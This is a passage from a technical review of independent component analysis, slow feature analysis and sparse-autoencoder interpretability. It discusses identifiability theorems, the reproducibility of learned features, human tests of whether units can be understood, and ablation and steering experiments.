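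Two sources are enough to see why. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be independent with unit variance, and rotate them by an angle $\phi$ to get $u_1 = r_1\cos\phi + r_2\sin\phi$ and $u_2 = -r_1\sin\phi + r_2\cos\phi$. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the logarithms of the two source densities. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent too, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of $u_1$ plus a function of $u_2$, so differentiating it once by each must give zero. The result of this differentiation is

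$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial u_1\,\partial u_2} = \sin\phi\cos\phi\,\big(h_2''(r_2) - h_1''(r_1)\big).$$

If $\phi$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, this is zero, and the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. At any other angle, $h_1''(r_1)$ must equal $h_2''(r_2)$ for every pair of values, which is possible only if both are the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, so the density is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the general case with a similar argument, assuming smooth densities.

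With two Gaussian sources, the joint density is

$$p(r_1, r_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(r_1^2 + r_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Axes turned by 30 degrees describe the data exactly as well as the original ones. A single Gaussian source does no harm, because the second derivative for the other source still varies.

### Checking the conditions

| Condition | Slow features | Activations of a trained network |
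|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | Fails for place and heading units, which divide one range among them | Doubtful, since related words and topics occur together |
| At most one Gaussian source | Usually holds, but can fail if the hidden quantities are themselves Gaussian | Doubtful, since some components look nearly Gaussian |
| Invertible linear mixture | Rules nothing out, since every set of units is a rotation of the features | Fails if the network stores more features than it has dimensions |

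The guarantee therefore does not apply to place or heading units. ICA may still have a single best rotation, though symmetry can prevent this. Suppose the rat faces all directions equally often and ICA has found the best eight heading units. Shifting all their tuning curves by 10 degrees gives another rotation of the same slow features. Each shifted unit takes each value as often as before, so FastICA and CuBICA would score both sets equally. Chance details of the recording therefore decide the directions in which the units peak. A rectangular room is less of a problem, because only two reflections and a half-turn leave it unchanged.

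ICA can determine the strongly non-Gaussian components of a network's activations, but the nearly Gaussian ones remain ambiguous because rotating them among themselves barely changes the score. This may be why most of the unclear components in Liu and Han's audit had very low kurtosis.

### Why independence is not enough for nonlinear mixtures

The guarantee covers linear mixtures, but the pixels a rat sees depend nonlinearly on its position. Suppose the rat's two coordinates, measured from the centre of an arena, are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Its distance and compass bearing from the centre are then also independent of each other. Both pairs describe the position completely, and independence gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

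Darmois showed in 1952 that this is no special case. For two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$z = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1),$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the observed values. This is the rank of $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever $x_1$ is, so $z$ is independent of $x_1$. The same construction works after replacing $x_1$ with almost any other function of the data, which means that almost anything can serve as an independent component. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the result in 1999. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, assuming non-Gaussian sources does not help, because a further transformation can give the outputs any distribution.

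### How temporal structure can restore uniqueness

Darmois's construction does not use the order of the data. If the sources are also independent across time, the present value of one carries no information about past values of another, which rules out many of the false solutions.

Time-contrastive learning, which *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) introduced, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to recognise which segment each time point comes from. It assumes independent sources whose distributions, for example their variances, change from segment to segment. In a simple version of the theory, source $i$ has the log density $b_i(r_i) + \lambda_{\tau,i}\,q_i(r_i)$ in segment $\tau$, up to a constant. Subtracting the log density of the data in segment 0 removes everything that all segments share, including the terms that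 describe the nonlinear mixing:

$$\log p_\tau(x) - \log p_0(x) = \sum_i (\lambda_{\tau,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\, q_i(r_i) + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is a linear mixture of functions of single sources. With more segments than sources, and enough variation between the segments, only this linear mixture remains, and linear ICA can solve it. The method recovers $q_i(r_i)$ instead of the source $r_i$, so if $q_i$ is a square, the sign of the source is lost.

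Time-contrastive learning resembles SFA followed by ICA, in that a nonlinear step using temporal information precedes a linear ICA step that does not use it. But the ICA step that produces place units has no independent quantities to find, unlike the one in time-contrastive learning.

Permutation-contrastive learning does not require the distributions to change. It trains a network to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring time points from pairs with a random time index. According to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), it can separate sources with identical distributions if their dependence over time is sufficiently non-Gaussian.

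In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) model how sources change between frames. They measured more than 300,000 changes in the outlines of objects in natural videos and found that position and size mostly change very little but occasionally jump. Their model gives a change $\delta$ in one source a probability density proportional to $e^{-\lambda|\delta|^\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means sparser changes, and a value of about 0.5 fitted the videos best.

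They prove that the sources are unique up to order and sign if $\alpha$ is below 2. The proof also assumes independent sources, images that determine the sources, and a model with the correct $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. The limit is 2 because rotation preserves the sum of squared changes. For example, a jump of length 1 along one axis becomes a change of 0.71 along each of two axes after a rotation by 45 degrees. The squared changes still add up to 1, but the absolute changes add up to 1.41. A measure based on absolute changes can therefore distinguish between rotations of equally slow features, while SFA cannot because it uses squared changes.

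Real data violate several of these assumptions, and the results are mixed. On pedestrian outlines from driving videos, with the longer of two gaps between frames, the method reached an average correlation of 79.6 per cent with the true position and size, compared with 67.6 and 58.5 per cent for two earlier methods. On artificial shapes that moved like objects in natural videos, all three methods scored between 48 and 52 per cent. A version with $\alpha = 2$ did much worse, as the theory predicts.

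Slowness can also resolve the ambiguity. In *Independent Slow Feature Analysis and Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, Blaschke, Zito and Wiskott (2007) argued that slowness and independence together give a unique solution, because distorting a source nonlinearly tends to make it vary faster. Sprekeler and colleagues used the theory of slow features to extend SFA into a method called xSFA. In that theory, if the sources are independent, the slowest function of each source rises or falls steadily with the source, so it matches the source apart from some stretching. These functions are hard to pick out because other functions of a slow source may vary more slowly than the slowest function of a faster source.

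1. Expand the mixture nonlinearly, run linear SFA, and keep the slowest output as the first source.
2. Compute many nonlinear functions of this source, and subtract from the expanded signals everything that correlates with them.
3. Run linear SFA on what remains. The slowest output is now the second source.
4. Repeat for further sources, each time also removing functions that combine the sources already found.

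The researchers tested xSFA on pairs of excerpts from string quartets, combined by a spiral-shaped nonlinear function. Half a second of sound was enough for the estimates to reach median correlations above 0.99 with the first source and 0.95 with the second. With enough data, both correlations exceeded 0.9 for more than 90 per cent of the pairs, compared with about 70 per cent in the earlier work by Blaschke and colleagues. When the researchers mixed six artificial sources, errors accumulated, and only four of the six estimates reached a correlation of 0.9 with 100,000 samples.

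The sources must also differ in speed. The method can resolve relative differences in delta values down to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the length of the recording divided by the time over which the signals stay correlated. Separating two sources whose delta values differ by 5 per cent therefore requires a recording about 400 times as long as this correlation time.

None of these methods is designed to produce localised units. In a rectangular room with unequal sides, xSFA should recover one output that rises from west to east and another that rises from south to north. These are the true coordinates, but each varies across the whole room. So the theorems give no reason to regard a set of place units as the one correct description of position.

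### Reruns and false components

FastICA starts from random weights and can end at a local optimum even when there is one best solution, so one run is not enough to tell how much the components depend on those weights.

Icasso, a software package by Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen, runs FastICA many times with new starting weights, randomly resampled data, or both. It then groups the components from all the runs into clusters by their absolute correlation with one another. A tight cluster that stands apart from the others indicates a component that appeared in nearly every run. Artoni (2014) also uses resampling to assess the reliability of ICA components of electrical brain activity. This matters because researchers routinely use ICA to remove eyeblinks from these recordings. Pontifex, Gwizdala and colleagues (2017), in *Variability of ICA decomposition may impact EEG signals*, warn that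 little is known about how ICA's uncertainty affects the cleaned signal.

Rerunning ICA from new starting weights reveals local optima, and rerunning it on resampled data reveals dependence on particular data. Video needs to be resampled in whole stretches. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so resampling them one by one leaves nearly the same recording and makes components look too reliable. Heading units can instead look less reliable than they are, because small changes in the data may shift the whole set around the circle of headings. Icasso would then find loose clusters even though every run represents heading equally well.

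A search over many directions can also find sparse outputs in pure noise. If the data are $n$ independent samples of Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ much larger than $d$, and a direction points at one of the samples, its output is about $\sqrt{d}$ for that sample and looks Gaussian for the rest. Its excess kurtosis is then about $d^2/n$. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, this is 59 with 10,000 samples, 5.9 with 100,000 and 0.6 with a million. The $\log\cosh$ contrast function reduces this effect, but checking the output on new data is a better safeguard, because a direction fitted to noise will not give a sparse output there.

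The problem becomes extreme when there are about as many dimensions as samples. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) notes that a search can then find any pattern, even though most directions look Gaussian. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) works out what happens when the search is for the lowest kurtosis. If the data are pure noise, with an even number of samples $n$ and at least $n-1$ dimensions, some direction has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, which would normally indicate two perfectly separate groups.

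Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, describe the false components that ICA produces when there are too few samples or too much noise. Each consists of a single spike. If the data change mostly slowly, with power that falls as 1/frequency, ICA produces broader bumps instead, and the researchers argue that ICA alone cannot solve this problem.

Bumps are the greater danger for slow features, because they look like place units when the training path never crosses itself. Having many frames does little to prevent them, because the risk depends on the number of independent stretches. In any one direction, the measured excess kurtosis of Gaussian noise typically differs from zero by about $\sqrt{24/n}$, where $n$ is the number of independent samples. That is 0.015 for 100,000 independent samples but 0.49 for 100 independent stretches, and a search over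 all mixtures of 16 features will find higher values.

### How many SAE features recur

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a larger reproducibility problem, because they must learn thousands of directions by gradual training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

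In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of the features were shared between runs. Across nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of the features were shared.

Many of the unmatched features were still readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something different. A single SAE therefore misses readable features that another run would find.

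Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the criterion was looser and the model and dictionary size were different. They classed features as stable if they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

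| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK (keeps the largest 64) | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most reproducible type also reconstructs the activations least accurately. More training made the TopK SAEs' features more stable, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

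Larger dictionaries are less reproducible. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across seeds for 91.8 per cent of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0 per cent in one of 4,096, and 54.5 per cent in one of 32,768.

Some high reproducibility figures reflect a shared starting point. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), 84 per cent of features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 across two seeds. But more than 99.5 per cent also kept their position in the list, which would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the advantage of archetypal SAEs, a variant designed for stability, to shared starting weights. It proposes another training method that made independently trained SAEs more alike.

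Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether unstable features are just noise, and found that the directions of those in one SAE spanned much the same subspace as those in another. In a test on artificial data, they used 80 features in general directions and 20 that shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with equally slow features, the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it. The artificial test is only a loose match for GPT-2, because the unstable features there effectively filled about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, far more than a plane.

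A readable explanation is a poor guide to whether a feature is stable. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but many scored well in automatic tests of their explanations.

### A test for false discoveries

A researcher who searches thousands of features for those related to, say, sentiment will find some that appear related only by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but carry no extra information about the label.

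The study used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. From an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on the small model Pythia-70M, it took the 512 with the highest average activity. A classifier then received the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Each feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its knockoff. If a feature carries no information of its own about sentiment, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores is thus an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar chose the cut-off so that this estimate was at most 10 per cent of the selected features, and 129 of the 512 passed.

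On average over many repetitions, at most 10 per cent of the selected features should be false, or about 13 of the 129. This guarantee assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features correctly. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but many SAE features are zero for most inputs, so the true error rate could be higher. The study covers only one layer of one model, with one random seed.

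The paper's conclusion that 75 per cent of the features represent noise or spurious correlations goes too far. A feature for place names may be real but unrelated to sentiment. The test can also miss a relevant feature if another one already provides the same information. It produces a useful list of features associated with one label, but this is much narrower than the title suggests.

### Stable, true and used

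A component is stable if it reappears in another run or another recording. It is a true cause if it corresponds to a separate quantity that helped generate the data. A network uses it if changing it changes what the network computes later. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

A unit for the north-east corner of a room might appear in every run even though no separate cause corresponds to that corner. Conversely, two Gaussian quantities that change at the same speed can be real causes of a recording, but neither linear ICA nor linear SFA can separate them.

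Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, passed the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing a set of stable features worsened prediction more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more of the unstable features because these are active less often. This is evidence that the model depends on the stable features as a group, but it does not show that the model depends on any particular one. Enkhbayar did not intervene on the model, and acknowledges that an association with sentiment does not imply causal importance.

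In the simulated rat, the question of whether the ICA outputs are used arises only once another system, such as a navigation agent, receives them as input.

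## What a readable component does and does not show

An observer can learn from a label such as "north-east corner" when a unit responds, but not whether the unit helps a system do anything. Lange and colleagues tested whether slow features are useful by giving them to an agent that had to find a red cube in simulated rooms.

### Slow features in a navigation agent

The agent learned by trial and error with PPO, a standard algorithm with no built-in map or planning. At each step it received 32 slow features of the current image, without an ICA step. Other agents received either 32 principal components of the image or the output of a convolutional network (a common type of image-processing network) that learned together with the agent. The table shows the average episode length in steps, counting turns as steps, so lower is better.

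| Environment | Slow features | Principal components | Convolutional network | Random moves | Good route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star maze, cube always in the same arm | 69 | 773 | 415 | 1,134 | 36 |
| Star maze, cube anywhere | 147 | 1,005 | 309 | 1,073 | 16 |
| Two rooms that look alike | 277 | 179 | 266 | 300 | 76 |
| Four rooms of different colours | 232 | 222 | 187 | 231 | 53 |

Each value for a trained agent is an average over five training runs. The last column comes from people who could see a plan of the environment. Episodes ended after 1,500 steps in the star maze, 300 in the two rooms and 250 in the four rooms, whether or not the agent had found the cube.

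Slow features were clearly best in the star maze. When the cube always lay in the same arm, the best agent turned towards that arm even if the cube was out of sight, which requires information about the agent's position and heading. A second convolutional network with a layout similar to the SFA network's needed 652 steps, so the layout does not explain the advantage of slow features.

In the other two environments, slow features did worse than the best alternative. In the one with two rooms, the features repeated from one room to the other because the rooms looked alike. In the one with four coloured rooms, the agent with slow features did no better than random moves and ignored the cube even when it was in view. Lange and colleagues had trained SFA in empty rooms, so the training did not favour features that encode a cube.

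They also checked whether the features contained the agent's heading. It was not visible in many of their plots of the first six features, because SFA tends to encode heading in later ones, but a linear regression on all 32 features recovered it to within a few degrees. The same regression worked about as well on the principal components, whose agent did badly in the star maze. It failed on the main dimensions of the convolutional network's output, yet that network's agent was the best in the four coloured rooms. Being able to decode heading from a set of features was therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would navigate with them. (The comparison covers only heading, and an agent also needs to know its position.)

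In an appendix, Lange and colleagues accept that only ICA turns information about location into place fields, but they dispute an earlier claim by Schönfeld and Wiskott that it is necessary for separating head directions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Regression can recover heading from the whole set of features without ICA, but obtaining a unit that responds to a single direction does require it.

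The agent itself would probably gain little from ICA. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the features, so it can undo any rotation. ICA might still change how fast the agent learns, which Lange and colleagues did not test.

### Information in one unit and in the whole set

Localised units make some questions easier to answer, such as whether the rat is in a certain corner, and others harder, such as how far it is from the west wall. In the ideal rectangular room, a single slow feature, the half cosine from west to east, accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variance in the rat's distance from that wall. ICA distributes this feature over its 16 place units, so each accounts for only about 6 per cent on average.

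Even when one unit clearly encodes a place, other units may encode it too. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, researchers showed views of a virtual room to networks designed for object recognition, including some with random weights. Many units met the criteria neuroscientists use for place, head-direction or border cells. A linear readout could estimate position, heading and distance to the nearest wall, even after the researchers removed the most strongly tuned units. They concluded that these cell types have no special role in representing space.

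The journal *eLife* published the paper with its reviews, in which one reviewer objected strongly to this conclusion. The reviewer wrote that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. According to the reviewer, a proper test would let a network navigate and then disable its tuned units. The reviewer also pointed to experiments that manipulated place cells in living animals. The researchers replied that they were offering a null hypothesis that claims about special cell types should have to beat.

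The removal test shows that finding place-like units in a network is weak evidence that the network's spatial information depends on them. The reviewer is right that the test provides little evidence about animals.

A set of 16 ICA units is less redundant than a large recognition network. The units are uncorrelated, so no weighted sum of the other 15 can replace a missing one. A nonlinear readout might still work without it, because all 16 depend on the same two coordinates.

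Strongly tuned units may also have little influence on later stages. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) examines a network trained to work out its location. Some of its hidden units had stable place fields, but the units with stronger connections to the output tended to be less selective for place. Connection strength is only a rough measure of influence, since a strong connection from a unit that rarely responds may seldom matter.

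### What the strongest responses leave out

People usually label a component by the inputs that activate it most, which can leave out part of its response. For example, the ideal heading unit made from eight slow features responds above half its maximum for about 13 per cent of headings, and these supply about 70 per cent of its variance. The other 30 per cent comes from weaker responses at other headings. A label such as "facing north-east" leaves out these weaker responses, but a later stage that computes a weighted sum of the units still receives them.

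A label that covers only a feature's positive values can miss half of what the feature encodes. For the slowest position feature of a room, a large positive value might mean the north end and a large negative value the south end. Liu and Han therefore allow a separate label for each side of an ICA component. When a pattern was unclear, their annotators also looked at medium, near-zero and opposite-sign responses to avoid explaining only the extremes.

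### How well people can predict a unit's responses

If people understand a unit, they should be able to predict its response to an image they have not seen. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 units from nine vision models. Participants saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new images activated it more strongly.

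When the new images were also extreme cases, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Newer and larger models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old at the time.

The researchers then repeated the test on two models with less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply even when the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile, meaning it activated the unit more than 99 per cent of images did. When participants had only synthetic images to learn from, they did little better than chance. The units' responses tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that the weaker ones formed a separate group with a different cause. An explanation based on a unit's most extreme responses can therefore fail on responses that are strong but less extreme.

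*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes another version of the test, which Zimmermann and other researchers introduced in 2021. Both new images are copies of one photograph, each with a different part hidden behind a square. Participants have to judge which hidden part affects the unit's activation more, so recognising the general theme of the images that activate it most strongly is not enough.

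These tests can also make units look more understandable than they are. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-image test but replaced the most activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which show almost nothing about what activates it. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent on the model ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32, probably because the least activating examples let them rule out one answer. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. Those scores are about 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

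Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests in which participants could not find the answer by eliminating a wrong one. In the first, participants saw examples of what activates a feature and clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the second, participants described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The features came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In total, 377 participants passed the quality checks.

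| Model | Training | Pointing score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores for both pointing and agreement. A person's sense of understanding a feature is therefore an unreliable check on its label.

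Features that responded to small, compact parts of an image were easier to understand. Compactness here is measured within the image, whereas a place field is compact on the floor of the room. Across the six models, compactness had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score and 0.82 with agreement. The agreement result is cleaner evidence, because the researchers used the same heatmaps to measure compactness and to score the clicks. Six models are also very few for a correlation.

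Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among single units. They found no reliable link between how easy a unit was to understand and either how concentrated its response was within an image or how rarely it responded. The two results may differ because one concerns averages for whole models and the other individual units, which can each respond to several unrelated things.

### Changing a component and watching the output

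To find out whether a network uses a component, researchers change its value and let the network continue from there. If $x$ is the activation vector, the changed vector is

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction in which the activations move when component $i$ rises. Setting $\alpha = -u_i$ cancels the component's current value $u_i$, which is called ablation. Steering means choosing a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the component, usually to push the output towards whatever its label describes.

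Ablating a highly selective unit can have little effect. Suppose a later stage computes the score $\sum_i a_i u_i$. Ablating unit $i$ changes the score by $a_i u_i$. The unit's selectivity depends only on when $u_i$ is large, but the effect of ablating it also depends on the weight $a_i$, which may be close to zero.

Several units can also support the same decision. If five units each add 1 to the score of the correct class and the next-highest class scores 3, removing any one of the five leaves the decision unchanged, but removing three reverses it. So even if removing a unit does not change the decision, the network may still use that unit.

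Sharma found that an image region can matter much more to a classifier's prediction than the feature that activates on it. The experiment used eight SAE features of an aircraft classifier, chosen because they looked interpretable, and the 50 image patches that activated each one most. Blurring the area around these patches changed the predicted aircraft in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for areas chosen at random. Removing the feature from every position in the image never changed the prediction.

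Blurring an area, as in the first test, also removes everything else the classifier could see there, including evidence that other features carry, so this test can't show on its own that the classifier relies on these features. The second test removes only the feature, and its effect was small. Sharma measured the lead of the correct class over its closest rival. Blurring reduced this lead by 4.9 on average, and removing the feature reduced it by 0.11.

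A feature can respond to only one class even when its region matters little to the decision. The 50 patches that most activated one feature all came from Boeing 737s and mainly showed the rear landing gear, but blurring the surrounding area changed only 4 per cent of predictions. For a less specific feature, which responded mostly to the fairings under the wings, blurring changed 54 per cent.

Ablating groups of components can have much larger effects. Zhao and colleagues improved CLIP's bird classification by deleting its background components together. This is good evidence that the classification depended on them as a group, but not that each one mattered.

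### Whether more readable features are more useful

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 SAEs trained on three language models. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured how readable each SAE's features were and how well those features worked for steering.

To measure readability, the researchers had a language model write a description of each feature from example texts, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. To measure steering, they strengthened a feature while the model was answering an instruction. A language model judge then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the feature's concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating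 pulls the whole score down.

The link between the readability and steering scores was positive but weak. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of SAEs, was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token. At about 520 and 820 active features, it was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

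Steering worked poorly overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. The researchers suspected that many features have little influence on the output, so they strengthened one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Keeping only the features that caused suitably large changes raised the average scores to between 0.29 and 0.40.

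More readable SAEs did not benefit more from this selection. The correlation between readability and percentage improvement was −0.069, and its confidence interval included zero. This correlation does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between readability and usefulness widens among the most effective features. An SAE that steers well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain, so the improvement is a poor substitute for the final score.

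The study also compares whole SAEs, so it does not show whether readable features within one SAE steer better than unreadable ones. Its main result still matters for choosing between SAEs, because a better readability score is only a modest reason to expect better steering.

A likely reason for the weak link is that one score measures how well the description predicts which texts activate a feature, while the other measures how the feature affects the model's output once it is active. For example, a feature could detect recipes perfectly but do almost nothing to make a model write one.

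### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers can defend reading components without claiming that a label proves a causal role. Liu and Han call their labels working hypotheses, and one of their tests shows how an experiment can correct a label. A GPT-2 component responded strongly to "after" in a sentence about playing outside after finishing homework. Replacing the word with "when" reduced the response from 22.4 to 1.0 in absolute value. The component responded just as strongly, at 22.7, to "after" in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball. The label therefore has to be the word itself rather than one event following another in time, which an annotator might have inferred from the homework sentence alone.

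A second example separates format from topic. Another component responded strongly to the paper "Attention Is All You Need" when it appeared in a reference list, but hardly responded to an ordinary sentence about the same paper and its lead researcher. Without the ordinary sentence for comparison, "machine-learning research" would have been a reasonable label for the component.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* sets a higher standard for explanations of vision models. People must be able to understand them, test them with controlled experiments, and use them to make precise changes to the model's behaviour. Most labels in this field meet the first two conditions at best. The *eLife* reviewer makes the related point that in neuroscience, "place cell" names an observed firing pattern and need not be a claim about the cell's purpose.

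This defence is sound as long as the label describes only when a component responds, because a failed ablation does not refute that description. However, matched examples test only the alternatives that an annotator thinks of, so a component with a second, unrelated meaning could pass every test of its first. Inputs drawn at random from different levels of response are more likely to reveal the second meaning.

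Stronger claims need other kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The unit responds to X | Correct predictions for new inputs that differ only in whether they contain X |
| X explains the unit's responses in general | Correct predictions for medium, weak and opposite-sign responses too |
| Information about X is concentrated in the unit | A readout from this unit does nearly as well as one from the whole set, and a readout from the other units does clearly worse |
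| The network uses the unit | Ablating it changes the output more than ablating other units that are equally active |
| The network uses the unit as a signal for X | Changing its value has the same effect as a real change in X and leaves unrelated behaviour alone |

The navigation agent would suit the last of these tests. An experimenter could train it on ICA units, place it in one arm of the star maze, and set the units to the values they normally have in another arm. If the agent then turned as though it were in the other arm, that would be strong evidence that it uses the units to tell where it is. Raising only the unit for the other arm would be a weaker test, because the units for the agent's real position would still be active and the agent would receive a combination of values that never occurred in training.
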